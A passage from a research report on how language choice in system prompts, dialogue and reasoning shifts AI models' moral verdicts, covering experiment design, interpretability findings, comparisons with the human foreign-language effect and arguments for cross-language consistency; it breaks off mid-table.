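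An experiment with only a few dilemmas could find an effect in either direction by accident. It would need a wide range of them, including everyday conflicts and cases like the footbridge and switch dilemmas, with several independent translations of both the dilemmas and the system prompt. Several versions of the system prompt are necessary because a quirk in one Arabic version might affect only Arabic conversations. A quirk that made the model harsher whatever the language of the conversation would cancel out.

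The prompt format should stay the same across all language combinations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that small edits to a story had little effect on verdicts, while changes to the prompt's structure, such as asking for the verdict before or after the explanation, systematically changed whom the models blamed. The model could answer with a number that is written the same way in every language, and the order of the options could be switched in half the runs.

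A general claim about mismatches needs evidence from several language pairs. Four languages, such as English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, give 16 combinations of system prompt and dialogue language, of which 4 are matched and 12 are mismatched. The mismatched combinations cover six language pairs, three of which don't include English.

A multi-turn version could place the dilemma after a few unrelated messages. These earlier messages should be written in advance, since the conversations would otherwise develop differently. In some runs, the user could switch languages just before the dilemma. Another useful control would move the system prompt's text into the user's first message to check whether the system role makes a difference.

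### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose that the model accepts the sacrifice about half the time and that the experimenter wants to detect a mismatch effect of 10 percentage points. With n independent runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the mismatch effect is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5/√n.

To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin that puts 80% of results beyond the threshold. So

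n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.10)² = 14² = 196,

or about 200 runs per condition and 800 in total. Halving the effect to 5 points quadruples the number to 784 per condition.

The runs have to be independent for this to hold. Two hundred runs of the footbridge dilemma would measure the mismatch effect for that dilemma only, and with the temperature at zero they would mostly repeat the same answer. If the effect varies between dilemmas, the experimenter needs more dilemmas, not just more runs. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. With m dilemmas, each appearing r times in every condition, the standard error becomes

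√(0.15²/m + 0.25/(m × r)).

To detect an average effect of 10 points with the same 80% chance, it must be no larger than about 3.6 points.

| Dilemmas (m) | Runs of each per condition (r) | Total runs per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.7 points |
| 215 | 1 | 215 | 3.6 points |

With ten dilemmas, no number of runs would be enough, because the first term alone gives a standard error of 4.7 points. With 215 dilemmas, one run of each per condition is enough. Four languages would require 16 × 215 = 3,440 runs per model, or 13,760 if the experimenter also set the reasoning language to each of the four in turn. Jin and colleagues gave each of their models about seven times as many prompts, so the number of runs is not a serious obstacle.

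Showing that a mismatch makes no important difference would take more data. With 215 dilemmas, the 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a true effect of 5 points. Piccolo and colleagues set a margin of 2 points and called two systems equivalent only if the data excluded any larger difference. With a margin of 5 points, the moral experiment would need about 930 dilemmas to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the true effect were zero.

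## Why language changes a model's verdict

Even a large experiment on system prompts would show only where language matters, not how it changes the verdict. The cause could be how the model turns concepts into words, what it associates with those words, safety training that covers some languages better than others, the model's guess about who is asking, or weaker reasoning outside English. These explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different results when the system prompt, dialogue and reasoning are in different languages.

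### Shared concepts, separate words

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer adjusts these numbers, and the last one turns them into probabilities for the next token. Researchers search the activations for features, which are recurring patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as the idea of smallness or the French language.

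In a 2025 study on its Transformer Circuits Thread site, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages, while other features tracked the language of the sentence. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each sentence, although the new features had to be six times as strong as usual. The researchers could also change the output language without changing the rest of the task.

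Anthropic compared a model's features on paragraphs and their translations. The middle layers shared the most features across languages, while features in the first and last layers were largely specific to one language. Anthropic also reports that larger models share more features across languages. English still had a special position, because the shared features for "large" had a stronger direct influence on the English word than on its French or Chinese counterparts.

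Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether this sharing depends on English. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and scored each feature by how evenly it responded to the five languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a feature's activity in each language, then, scaled to run from 0 to 1,

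score = −(p₁ log p₁ + ... + p₅ log p₅) / log 5.

A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output, whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied the order in which a model settles the content and the language of its output. They paired translation tasks that had the same content but different language directions, one that the model handled well and one that it handled badly. They then copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied activations from an unrelated sentence.

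In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations from a successful translation into English at layer 16 usually switched the output to English. Copying from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so at this depth the activations carried a signal for English but no usable content. Content began to transfer one layer later. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying activations from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while copying from another question left it near the 25% expected from guessing. The model settled on a specific non-English language only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same stages in the same order.

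A model can use much the same concepts in two languages and still reach different verdicts, because its last layers turn those concepts into words separately for each language. A small bias in those layers matters most when the model is nearly undecided. Suppose the log-odds of the answer "at fault" are 0.2 in English and −0.2 in Arabic. The probability of that answer is then 55% in English and 45% in Arabic, so a model that always picks the likelier answer gives opposite verdicts. In a clear case, an equal shift, from 3.0 to 2.6, lowers the probability only from 95% to 93%. If the model writes out its reasoning first, an early difference in wording can also grow, since every word influences the ones after it.

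The sharing across languages is also incomplete. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B's representations of Japanese and Korean sentences don't fully converge with those of English sentences, even in the middle layers. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports that shared concepts appear early in training, but this evidence comes from translating single concepts. Antonyms and translations have fairly clear answers, unlike moral dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) identifies as an open question whether steering a model with an internal direction found in English text also works when the prompt is in another language.

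### Associations in the training text

A model learns which words tend to follow which, and moral vocabulary differs between languages. When it reasons in Arabic, considerations that are common in Arabic writing about families may come up more often, and once they are on the page they influence the verdict. If r stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of blame is a sum over all the reasoning the model might write:

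P(blame) = Σ P(r) × P(blame | r).

Changing the language can change P(r), how often each kind of reasoning appears, even if each kind leads to a given verdict equally often in every language. Suppose that, when judging the customer who told a wedding party about her brother's debt, a model mentions public shame in 30% of its English reasoning and 60% of its Arabic reasoning. In both languages, it blames her 80% of the time when it mentions shame and 40% of the time when it doesn't. It would then blame her 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52% of the time in English and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64% of the time in Arabic.

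Touchent's nuclear game partly fits this account. When Alpha was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.0 moral terms per explanation in Japanese and 0.2 in English. The word *dōgi* (moral duty) appeared in 37% of the Japanese explanations, while "moral" appeared in 3% of the English ones. Some of the overall gap may come from the word lists, since the Japanese list includes the common word for "sacrifice" and the English list has no equivalent.

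But Japanese did not bring moral language into every model's reasoning. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese, yet in its explanations it called the strike unnecessary and did not mention victims or morality. GPT-5.2 made the same strategic argument in both languages and nearly always launched. The models also wrote a public message to the other nation first, then made their decision, then explained it, so only the message could have carried such associations into the decision.

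The blame experiments by Li and colleagues are a better test, because the models reasoned before giving a verdict. Verdicts flipped between English and Chinese somewhat less often when the reasoning in the two languages was similar, and in only 3% of cases when the final explanations were especially similar too. But a model writes its explanation to fit its verdict, so opposite verdicts rarely come with near-identical explanations. The 3% figure is therefore not strong evidence that the content of the reasoning drives the verdict.

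In these experiments, the weights the models gave to loyalty and purity changed more with the language of the story than with the language of reasoning. On the Reddit conflicts, the weight on purity changed by an average of 0.12 when the story's language switched and 0.07 when the reasoning language did. On the Chinese-derived conflicts, the averages were 0.14 and 0.06. Reasoning in Chinese might also change these weights if it brought in different concerns, but the reasoning language mainly changed the models' overall severity. However, language models scored the English and Chinese versions of each story separately, and differences in those scores could make the story's language seem more important than it is.

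It is also hard to trace an association to its source. Farid and colleagues found that the matching documents differed by response language, but a match doesn't show that a document shaped the verdict.

### Uneven safety training

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on examples and ratings that teach it how to behave well, including when to refuse a request. If most of this material is in English, what the model learns from it may carry over only partly to other languages.

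Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, examined refusals in 14 languages. They averaged a model's activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

The directions from different languages were nearly parallel. When the researchers strengthened a direction derived from English, German or Thai, the models refused harmful requests more often in most of the other languages too. So the models don't seem to learn a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

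They did, however, separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from requests of the same kind and b its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. These are the averages for three models:

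| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The gap is large in Llama and very small in Gemma. The score is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In two of the three models, the language with the lowest refusal rate had a higher score than German.

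The study doesn't show that safety training caused the weaker separation. All the models had gone through that training, and a model that understands Thai less well might also confuse harmful and harmless requests. Comparing each model before and after safety training would help distinguish these causes.

Moral verdicts could work in a similar way, with a shared internal signal for wrongdoing that responds less reliably in some languages. There is some evidence that alignment training affects how models reason about values. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the direction in which step-by-step reasoning shifts a model's values depends on whether the model has had such training. But in Touchent's game, the Claude models usually launched nuclear strikes more often in English than in Japanese, which does not fit the idea that training mostly in English makes models more careful mainly in English.

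### A guess about the speaker

A model may use the language of a message to infer things about its writer. If a user asks in Arabic about a wedding, the model could infer that her family speaks Arabic and adapt its advice to the customs it associates with such families. The advice would then depend on what the model infers about her, and it should change if she mentions that she grew up in Toronto.

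In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu compared answering in a language with answering in English as one of its speakers. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answered each question in two ways. In the native-language condition, they received the translated question and answered in the language of the translation. In the persona condition, they received the English question and answered in English as a "native speaker" of the other language.

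The models also chose one of three broad actions to recommend: confronting the person or an authority, redirecting the conflict through compromise or mediation, or disengaging from it.

| Condition | Confront | Redirect | Disengage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

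Using the language lowered the models' rate of confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while the persona lowered it by 1.8, about a third as much. The result did not depend much on the exact wording of the persona. When Won and Hu kept only the translations that best preserved the meaning, the difference in confrontation between the two conditions had the same direction in each of the 12 languages as it did with the full set of questions.

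With the persona, the models' advice also used more positive and friendly words but gave less concrete help with planning a conversation or anticipating the other person's reaction. In one case, a boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to." In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, while in English as a Korean speaker it demanded that he take responsibility. The style comparisons are less certain than those of the chosen action because the researchers translated the native-language answers into English before analysing them, which can change how formal or friendly they sound.

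These results show that a persona is a poor substitute for using the language, but the model could still be responding to a guess about who the user is. A persona defines who the model is supposed to be, whereas a question in Korean is a clue about the user, and the model may respond differently to the two. The native-language condition also changed the language of both the question and the answer, so the study can't show which change was responsible. It also can't show which advice real Korean speakers would prefer.

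Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that both kinds of cue can matter. One model excused a couple by appealing to Chinese family culture, although the story never mentioned China. Ernie's verdicts changed with the identity in the instruction even when it kept reasoning in Chinese. But the language of the story, the more natural clue about the user, had no consistent effect across models.

### Weaker skills and shorter reasoning

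A model that understands a language less well can miss a detail that decides who is to blame. In the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into many fragments, and the early layers had to reassemble them before representing their meaning. Further training on Arabic, Chinese or German changed the late layers most, which suggests that part of the models' weakness in these languages lay in turning shared concepts back into words.

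A failure at that stage can hide a correct answer. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in word-translation tasks, a model's middle layers often contain the right answer in some other language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related failure, in which English words still dominate in the final layers and the model replies in the wrong language. This might be one reason some models keep reasoning in a language the experimenter told them not to use.

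A model may also reason more briefly in some languages. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that step-by-step reasoning makes models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical cues in a prompt, but more sensitive to risk. A model that reasons briefly might therefore be more easily swayed by a mention of an older brother's authority, for example. Dias Costa similarly attributes people's choices in a second language to the extra effort and a reduced ability to express reasons.

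Random errors alone can't explain why models were more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese, because random errors in a two-way verdict push the rate of blame towards 50%. The models tested by Li and colleagues blamed the writer in about 40% of the Reddit conflicts on average. If coin tosses replaced a fifth of those verdicts, the rate would rise to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42%, but reasoning in Chinese generally lowered it. Random errors could still plausibly explain verdicts that flip in both directions, and systematic errors or shorter reasoning could move the rate one way.

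### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation most naturally predicts for each of the three slots, and for any effect of mixing languages beyond the effect of each language alone.

| Explanation | System prompt language | Dialogue language | Reasoning language | Mixing in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words for shared concepts | Little effect | Little effect, except where sharing is incomplete | Larger effect | No effect |
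| Associations in training text | Some effect, as part of the context | Some effect | Largest effect, varying with the topic | Little effect |
| Uneven safety training | Safety instructions work less well in poorly covered languages | Model recognises harm less reliably | Less restraint in poorly covered languages | Possible, if training rarely included mixed conversations |
| Guess about the speaker | Little effect if the user's language is clear | Largest effect, shrinking if the user states a background | Little effect without a persona | Possible, if the languages give conflicting clues |
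| Weaker skills or shorter reasoning | Model follows instructions less well in weak languages | Model misses more details | More errors and less deliberation | Possible, if switching is itself demanding |

The best-supported difference is between the reasoning and dialogue columns. Li and colleagues and Touchent both found a larger effect from the requested reasoning language than from the dialogue language. This favours the first two explanations over the idea that the model is guessing about the user, because the user's message stayed in the same language when the reasoning language changed. Touchent's instruction also assigned no nationality, so a persona can't easily explain that result. But his evidence for the separate effects comes from one model in one scenario, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, three of the nine models account for most of the extra effect of reasoning language.

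Written reasoning can't be the only way language changes a verdict, because Vida and colleagues found differences between languages even when models answered only "1" or "2". Those differences could come from how the models read the dilemma, from concepts that are only partly shared across languages, or from how the models choose between the two digits.

Current data are less informative about the other columns. Neither experiment found a reliable mismatch effect, but the three explanations that allow for one don't require it. Nobody has tested the system prompt column with moral dilemmas, so an English prompt before an Arabic conversation could have any of the predicted effects.

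The first two explanations are the hardest to separate, because in both the language a model reasons in has a large effect on its verdict. An experimenter could translate a model's Chinese reasoning about an English story into English and give it back to the model before asking for a verdict. If the verdict stayed the same as with the Chinese text, the content of the reasoning would be responsible. If it changed to the verdict the model gives when it reasons in English, the language would matter apart from the content. The experimenter would also need to translate some English reasoning into Chinese and back, to check how many verdicts change through translation alone.

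## Whether models show the human pattern

Researchers who test models in several languages often mention the foreign-language effect in people. But a model that gives one verdict in English and another in Hindi doesn't necessarily share that effect, which has a direction and appears in some dilemmas more than others. If models do share it, four predictions follow:

1. A model accepts a sacrifice more often in a language it handles less well.
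2. The shift is larger in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, than in impersonal ones, such as the switch.
3. The shift shrinks as the model's command of the language improves.
4. Process dissociation or the CNI model shows weaker sensitivity to both harm and outcomes, and no stronger concern for outcomes.

In people, there is fairly good evidence for the contrast between the footbridge and switch dilemmas. The evidence on proficiency is mixed. In several experiments, only people's rejection of harm weakened.

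If a model accepts sacrifice more often in a language it handles poorly, that alone is weak evidence of the human pattern, because the model, like a person, may be guessing. Guessing could raise a low acceptance rate in the footbridge dilemma, but it would also lower a high rate in the switch dilemma, so a test needs both.

### Which language is native to a model

An experimenter first has to decide which language to treat as the model's native language. One candidate is the language with the largest share of the training text. For most models this is probably English, but companies rarely publish the figures, and a model from a Chinese company may have trained on a lot of both English and Chinese.

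The language in which a model performs best can depend on the test. In two studies from 2024, GPT-4 scored highest in English in both. ChatGPT scored highest in Russian in one and in Spanish in the other, but these scores were only one and three points above its English scores.

One explanation of the human effect is that people recall moral rules more easily in the language in which they learned them. By analogy, a model might apply its rules more reliably in the language of its alignment training, so of the three criteria, this one perhaps fits the explanation best. But developers seldom say what mix of languages they used in that training, and the three criteria could identify different languages for the same model.

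The analogy also fails in a more basic way, because a model learns its languages by the same process, from text, while people usually learn a native language at home and a foreign one years later, often in a classroom. For people, a foreign language is also more than a language they know less well, since the effect in Corey and colleagues' experiments appeared even in readers who said they had understood everything. If a model performs equally well in two languages, it is unclear what would make one of them foreign.

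Costa and colleagues separated the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of a particular language by testing Spanish speakers in English and English speakers in Spanish. The equivalent for models would be to test some trained mostly on English and others trained mostly on Chinese, each in both languages.

### Two early studies

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues asked whether models have a foreign-language effect. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, all long superseded, on four dilemmas in seven languages. In one, Heinz can save his dying wife by stealing a drug. In another, Monica did most of the work on a paper and must decide whether to make her friend Aisha first author.

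The researchers first asked the model for a verdict without guidance. They then added an ethical policy, such as putting loyalty above impartiality, and checked whether the model reached the verdict the policy required. Each dilemma had nine policies and their opposites, drawn from deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, which focuses on character.

If opposite policies require opposite verdicts, a model that ignored them and always gave the same verdict would be right half the time. Suppose a model follows the policy with probability s and otherwise gives a verdict unrelated to it. Then

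accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2 × accuracy − 1.

GPT-4's accuracy of 93.3% in English implies that it followed the policy about 87% of the time. In Hindi, its accuracy was 62.7%, which implies that it followed the policy only 25% of the time.

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, a psychology questionnaire based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops from self-interest through respect for social norms to abstract principles. The model resolves a dilemma and then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations, which earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. The P-score is the total for considerations from the principled stages. A model that ranks principled considerations only first and third scores 60.

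The table gives the averages from both studies, with accuracy in percent.

| | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy accuracy, GPT-4 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 69.9 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 62.7 |
| Policy accuracy, ChatGPT | 58.8 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 59.5 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Policy accuracy, Llama 2 | 78.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 47.3 | 41.2 | 50.7 |
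| P-score, GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | – | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| P-score, ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | – | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| P-score, Llama 2 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | – | 30.3 | – |

GPT-4's P-scores varied least across the five languages that all three models completed. Its highest and lowest scores were 8 points apart, compared with 12 for ChatGPT and 19 for Llama 2. ChatGPT's Hindi score is too low because it is the total for eight dilemmas divided by nine. The correct average is 28.8, still far below ChatGPT's scores in the other languages.

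In the policy test, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy varied by 31 points and ChatGPT's by only 10. ChatGPT was close to 50% everywhere, so it had little accuracy to lose. (Its Spanish and Swahili figures are identical at every level of detail in the published table, which may be a copying error.)

Neither study tested the human pattern. None of the dilemmas involves killing one person to save several, and the P-score measures the reasons a model selects, regardless of which option it chooses. Heinz's dilemma comes closest to a conflict between following a rule and saving a life. Without a policy, GPT-4 gave a single verdict in all 30 runs in every language except Hindi, where its verdicts split evenly. That split could reflect a move towards or away from the theft, but the model may also have failed to follow the Hindi text.

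The policy results loosely match the prediction of weaker sensitivity to both norms and outcomes, because all three models followed policies less well in Hindi than in English. But GPT-4 did better in Arabic, Russian and Spanish than in English when the policy was a general consequentialist principle. Following a stated policy is also a different task from weighing harm against lives without being told how.

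Agarwal and colleagues also measured two kinds of error. They defined bias as how often a model kept its original verdict when the policy required the other one, and confusion as how often it abandoned that verdict even though the policy supported it. A model with a firm moral leaning should show much bias and little confusion, while a model that is guessing should show both. They found the most bias in Hindi and Swahili, but say it is unclear whether this reflects cultural values or poor performance.

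Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a model may treat English as its native language. When asked a question in a language it knows less well, it would in effect translate the question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. If so, its verdict in Hindi should match its verdict in English except for translation errors, and the human effect shouldn't appear.

### Footbridge and switch tests since 2025

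More recent tests use the right dilemmas but don't compare languages. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet questions that Iranian volunteers had already answered in Persian, their native language, or in a foreign language. Both models chose to throw the switch when the options were pushing the man, throwing the switch or doing nothing. Both chose not to push him in a yes-or-no version of the footbridge dilemma. The study reports one answer from each model to each question, so it can't show whether the models would have answered differently in Persian.

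Its human results are further evidence that the pattern is unreliable even in people. In the footbridge dilemma, 37% of people answering in Persian would push the man, compared with 35% in English. In an experiment using the CNI model of moral judgment, also with Iranians, people were more sensitive to outcomes in Persian than in English. This contradicts the idea that a foreign language makes people more utilitarian, but it fits the prediction that a foreign language makes them less sensitive to outcomes.

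According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models disagreed about the footbridge dilemma in both their verdicts and their moral frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected pushing the man, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, on the grounds that it would use him as a mere means.

A shift between languages is hard to detect in a model that nearly always refuses to push. If a model pushes in 1% of English runs, a shift as large as the human one, with an odds ratio of about 1.79, would raise this to only 1.8% in a weaker language. An experimenter would need about 3,600 runs per language to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking the model to rate how acceptable the push is, or choosing dilemmas on which its answers are split, would make a shift easier to detect.

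Tests also need to control for the wording of the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of work by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, used six versions of the switch dilemma and four of the footbridge, with 100 runs of each. In one switch version, "yes" means leaving the lever alone, which helps distinguish a model that favours saving the five from one that tends to say yes. A test across languages would need the same check, because a model's tendency to agree could differ between English and Persian.

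The tools for measuring sensitivity to harm and outcomes already exist. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used the CNI questionnaire to compare models working alone with models working in groups. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) applied process dissociation to people, using ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas. A researcher could translate the questionnaire or the dilemmas and give a model both the original and the translation.

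No published test appears to have checked any of the four predictions directly. The table shows the closest evidence for each.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More sacrifice in a weaker language | Choices about self-driving cars, which vary by language | Direct harm, as on the footbridge |
| Larger shift in personal dilemmas | Footbridge and switch tests on recent models | A comparison between languages |
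| Smaller shift with better command of the language | Lower accuracy and P-scores in Hindi and Swahili | A choice about sacrifice |
| Weaker sensitivity to harm and outcomes | Models following stated policies less well in Hindi | Separate estimates for harm and outcomes |

The self-driving-car studies are less useful here than their size suggests. Nobody in their dilemmas uses direct force, so the dilemmas resemble the switch version of the trolley problem, where language has little or no effect on people's choices.

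Proficiency should be the easiest factor to vary because models are still much better in some languages than in others. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that five models scored between 86% and 96% on a set of ethics questions in English and between 54% and 87% in Vietnamese. If the human pattern holds, the models with the widest gaps between languages should change their answers to the footbridge dilemma the most.

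### Blaming less and sacrificing more

Li and colleagues note that bilingual people become more lenient when reasoning in a non-native language, much as their models did when reasoning in Chinese. But most of the human research they cite measured whether people would accept a sacrifice. Geipel and colleagues did find that people judged some everyday wrongs less harshly in a non-native language, but the evidence across studies is weak.

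A model can blame people less without accepting more sacrifices. Suppose it judges two bystanders, one who pushed the man and one who refused to and let five people die. A model that had become more lenient in general would blame both of them less, while a model with the human pattern would mainly blame the one who pushed less. Li and colleagues found a change in overall severity, with the order of the models' moral priorities largely intact, which looks more like general leniency. Having models judge both bystanders in each language would be a simple way to test this.

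One of their examples also fits poorly with the idea that a foreign language makes rules harder to recall. The administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The model called this censorship when everything was in English, but when everything was in Chinese it excused it as a way of keeping order, citing China's emphasis on "maintaining a clean cyberspace". The model was more lenient in Chinese because it invoked an additional norm. The researchers chose this example for its large change in moral considerations, so it may not be typical.

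The same study allows a rough comparison between models built around different languages, because it includes five models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Ernie, GLM, Kimi and Qwen) and eight from elsewhere. If leniency came from using a foreign language, the Chinese companies' models should be more lenient in English and the others more lenient in Chinese.

Both groups of models were more lenient in Chinese. On the Reddit conflicts, the Chinese companies' models blamed people 11.7 percentage points less often on average in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English one, and the other models 2.2 points less often. On the Chinese-derived conflicts, the differences were 7.1 and 1.6 points. Ernie accounts for part of the gap between the groups, but without it the Chinese companies' models still shifted by 8.7 and 5.4 points. On the Reddit conflicts, however, GLM blamed people more in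 Chinese.

This suggests an effect of Chinese, or of what these companies' models learned from Chinese text, rather than of the language being foreign to the model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even some Chinese companies' models could be strongest in English, and a few of the published rates are hard to reconcile with the flip rates. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause is Chinese in particular, any language other than English, or a mismatch between languages.

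### Restraint in the nuclear game

In Touchent's nuclear game, the Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese in at least one scenario. On a simple utilitarian reading, they should have launched more often, because a weaker language would reduce their reluctance to do harm. The prompt makes victory the goal and a launch the certain way to achieve it, much as pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma is the certain way to save the five.

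French and Portuguese don't fit the prediction either. Testing these four models on three scenarios in three non-English languages gives 36 comparisons with English. The launch rate was lower than in English in 17 of them, higher in 8 and the same in 11. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general loss of restraint outside English.

The game is an imperfect test because a launch saves nobody. Someone who counted lives instead of points would never launch, so restraint in Japanese could come from a stronger rejection of harm or from more concern for the people of the other nation. The scenario in which Alpha is losing is slightly more informative, since restraint there means giving up the goal set in the prompt. In that scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 launched about half as often in Japanese as in English, and 80% of its Japanese explanations used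 the word for "defeat", compared with 3% of its English ones. In one explanation, it acknowledged that it would lose without a launch, called this a matter of moral principle and accepted defeat.

Opus also departed from Dias Costa's prediction that justifications would be thinner in a second language. It wrote more about moral duty in Japanese than in English, but only after choosing its action.

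## Whether a model should give the same verdict in every language

Suppose the customer's brother lives abroad and asks the same assistant about the same quarrel in English. The assistant tells her in Arabic that she was wrong to shame him at the wedding, and tells him in English that she had every right to mention the debt. On one view, at least one of these answers must be a mistake. On another, a good adviser takes account of the community a person lives in, and language is a reasonable clue to it.

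### The case for one verdict

The brother and sister are asking about the same event, so the answer shouldn't depend on which of them asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a general rule that they should apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. In one of its examples, a model grades the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem for students named Mike and Maria, and both should get the same score. The language of a question seems as irrelevant to who was at fault as a student's name is to the quality of a proof.

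Unequal treatment of this kind is also hard to notice, because most users see only the answer in their own language. Someone who speaks two languages can ask in both, pick the verdict they prefer, and show only that one to the family.

There is also a practical argument for consistency across languages. OpenAI writes that as AI systems become more capable, people and institutions need clearer expectations of how those systems will behave. If a developer tests a model's moral advice in English, Arabic speakers can rely on the results only if the model behaves the same way in Arabic.

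However, consistent verdicts can still be wrong. For example, a model that judged every family by the customs of one country would pass a consistency test.

### The case for adapting

Announcing a debt at a wedding can be a small embarrassment or a lasting disgrace, depending on how the guests and the family take it. Someone can believe that humiliating a person without good reason is wrong everywhere and still expect different verdicts in different places, because the same words do different amounts of harm. This argument for adapting doesn't depend on the view that right and wrong vary between cultures. A more demanding argument, which does depend partly on that view, is that communities may reasonably disagree about principles, such as how much loyalty siblings owe each other, and that an outsider shouldn't overrule them.

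A uniform verdict might well come from English text and the people who train the models, which strengthens both arguments. When Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about divorce and abortion, its answers in every language stayed close to the range found in Western countries. Writing the principles down doesn't avoid the problem. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people write such documents, so the resulting models may reflect particular cultural perspectives.

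But people who share a language rarely all agree on moral questions. If a daughter asks in Arabic whether she may refuse her parents' demand, a model that gives the majority view among Arabic speakers takes her parents' side on a question that divides other families too. She may have sought outside advice because she already doubts that view.

Adaptation also needs limits. On contested moral questions such as euthanasia, OpenAI generally wants its models to present laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it wants them to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

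Even within those limits, the case for adapting applies to only some of the differences researchers have measured. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Touchent, the requested reasoning language changed decisions more than the input language did. A customer belongs to the same community whatever language the model reasons in or the developer used for the system prompt. The changes also don't clearly follow local values, since Farid and colleagues found no consistent link between the moral values of each language's judges and the model's choices.

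### What language reveals about a user

A model has to identify a community before it can adapt to it. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested how models do this for legal and administrative questions, where a wrong guess about the country is easier to recognise than in moral advice.

The study used 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", that named no country or national institution. A bilingual researcher prepared matching English and Mandarin Chinese versions. Four American and three Chinese models answered each version under three conditions: no system prompt, one asking for a direct and concise answer from "a helpful assistant", and one requiring a single answer. This gave 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 responses. For each response, an annotator who couldn't see which model had written it recorded the country whose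 rules it described.

These are the shares for all seven models together, calculated from the published figures for the American and Chinese groups:

| System prompt | Language of question | United States | China | Another country or region | Several, or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
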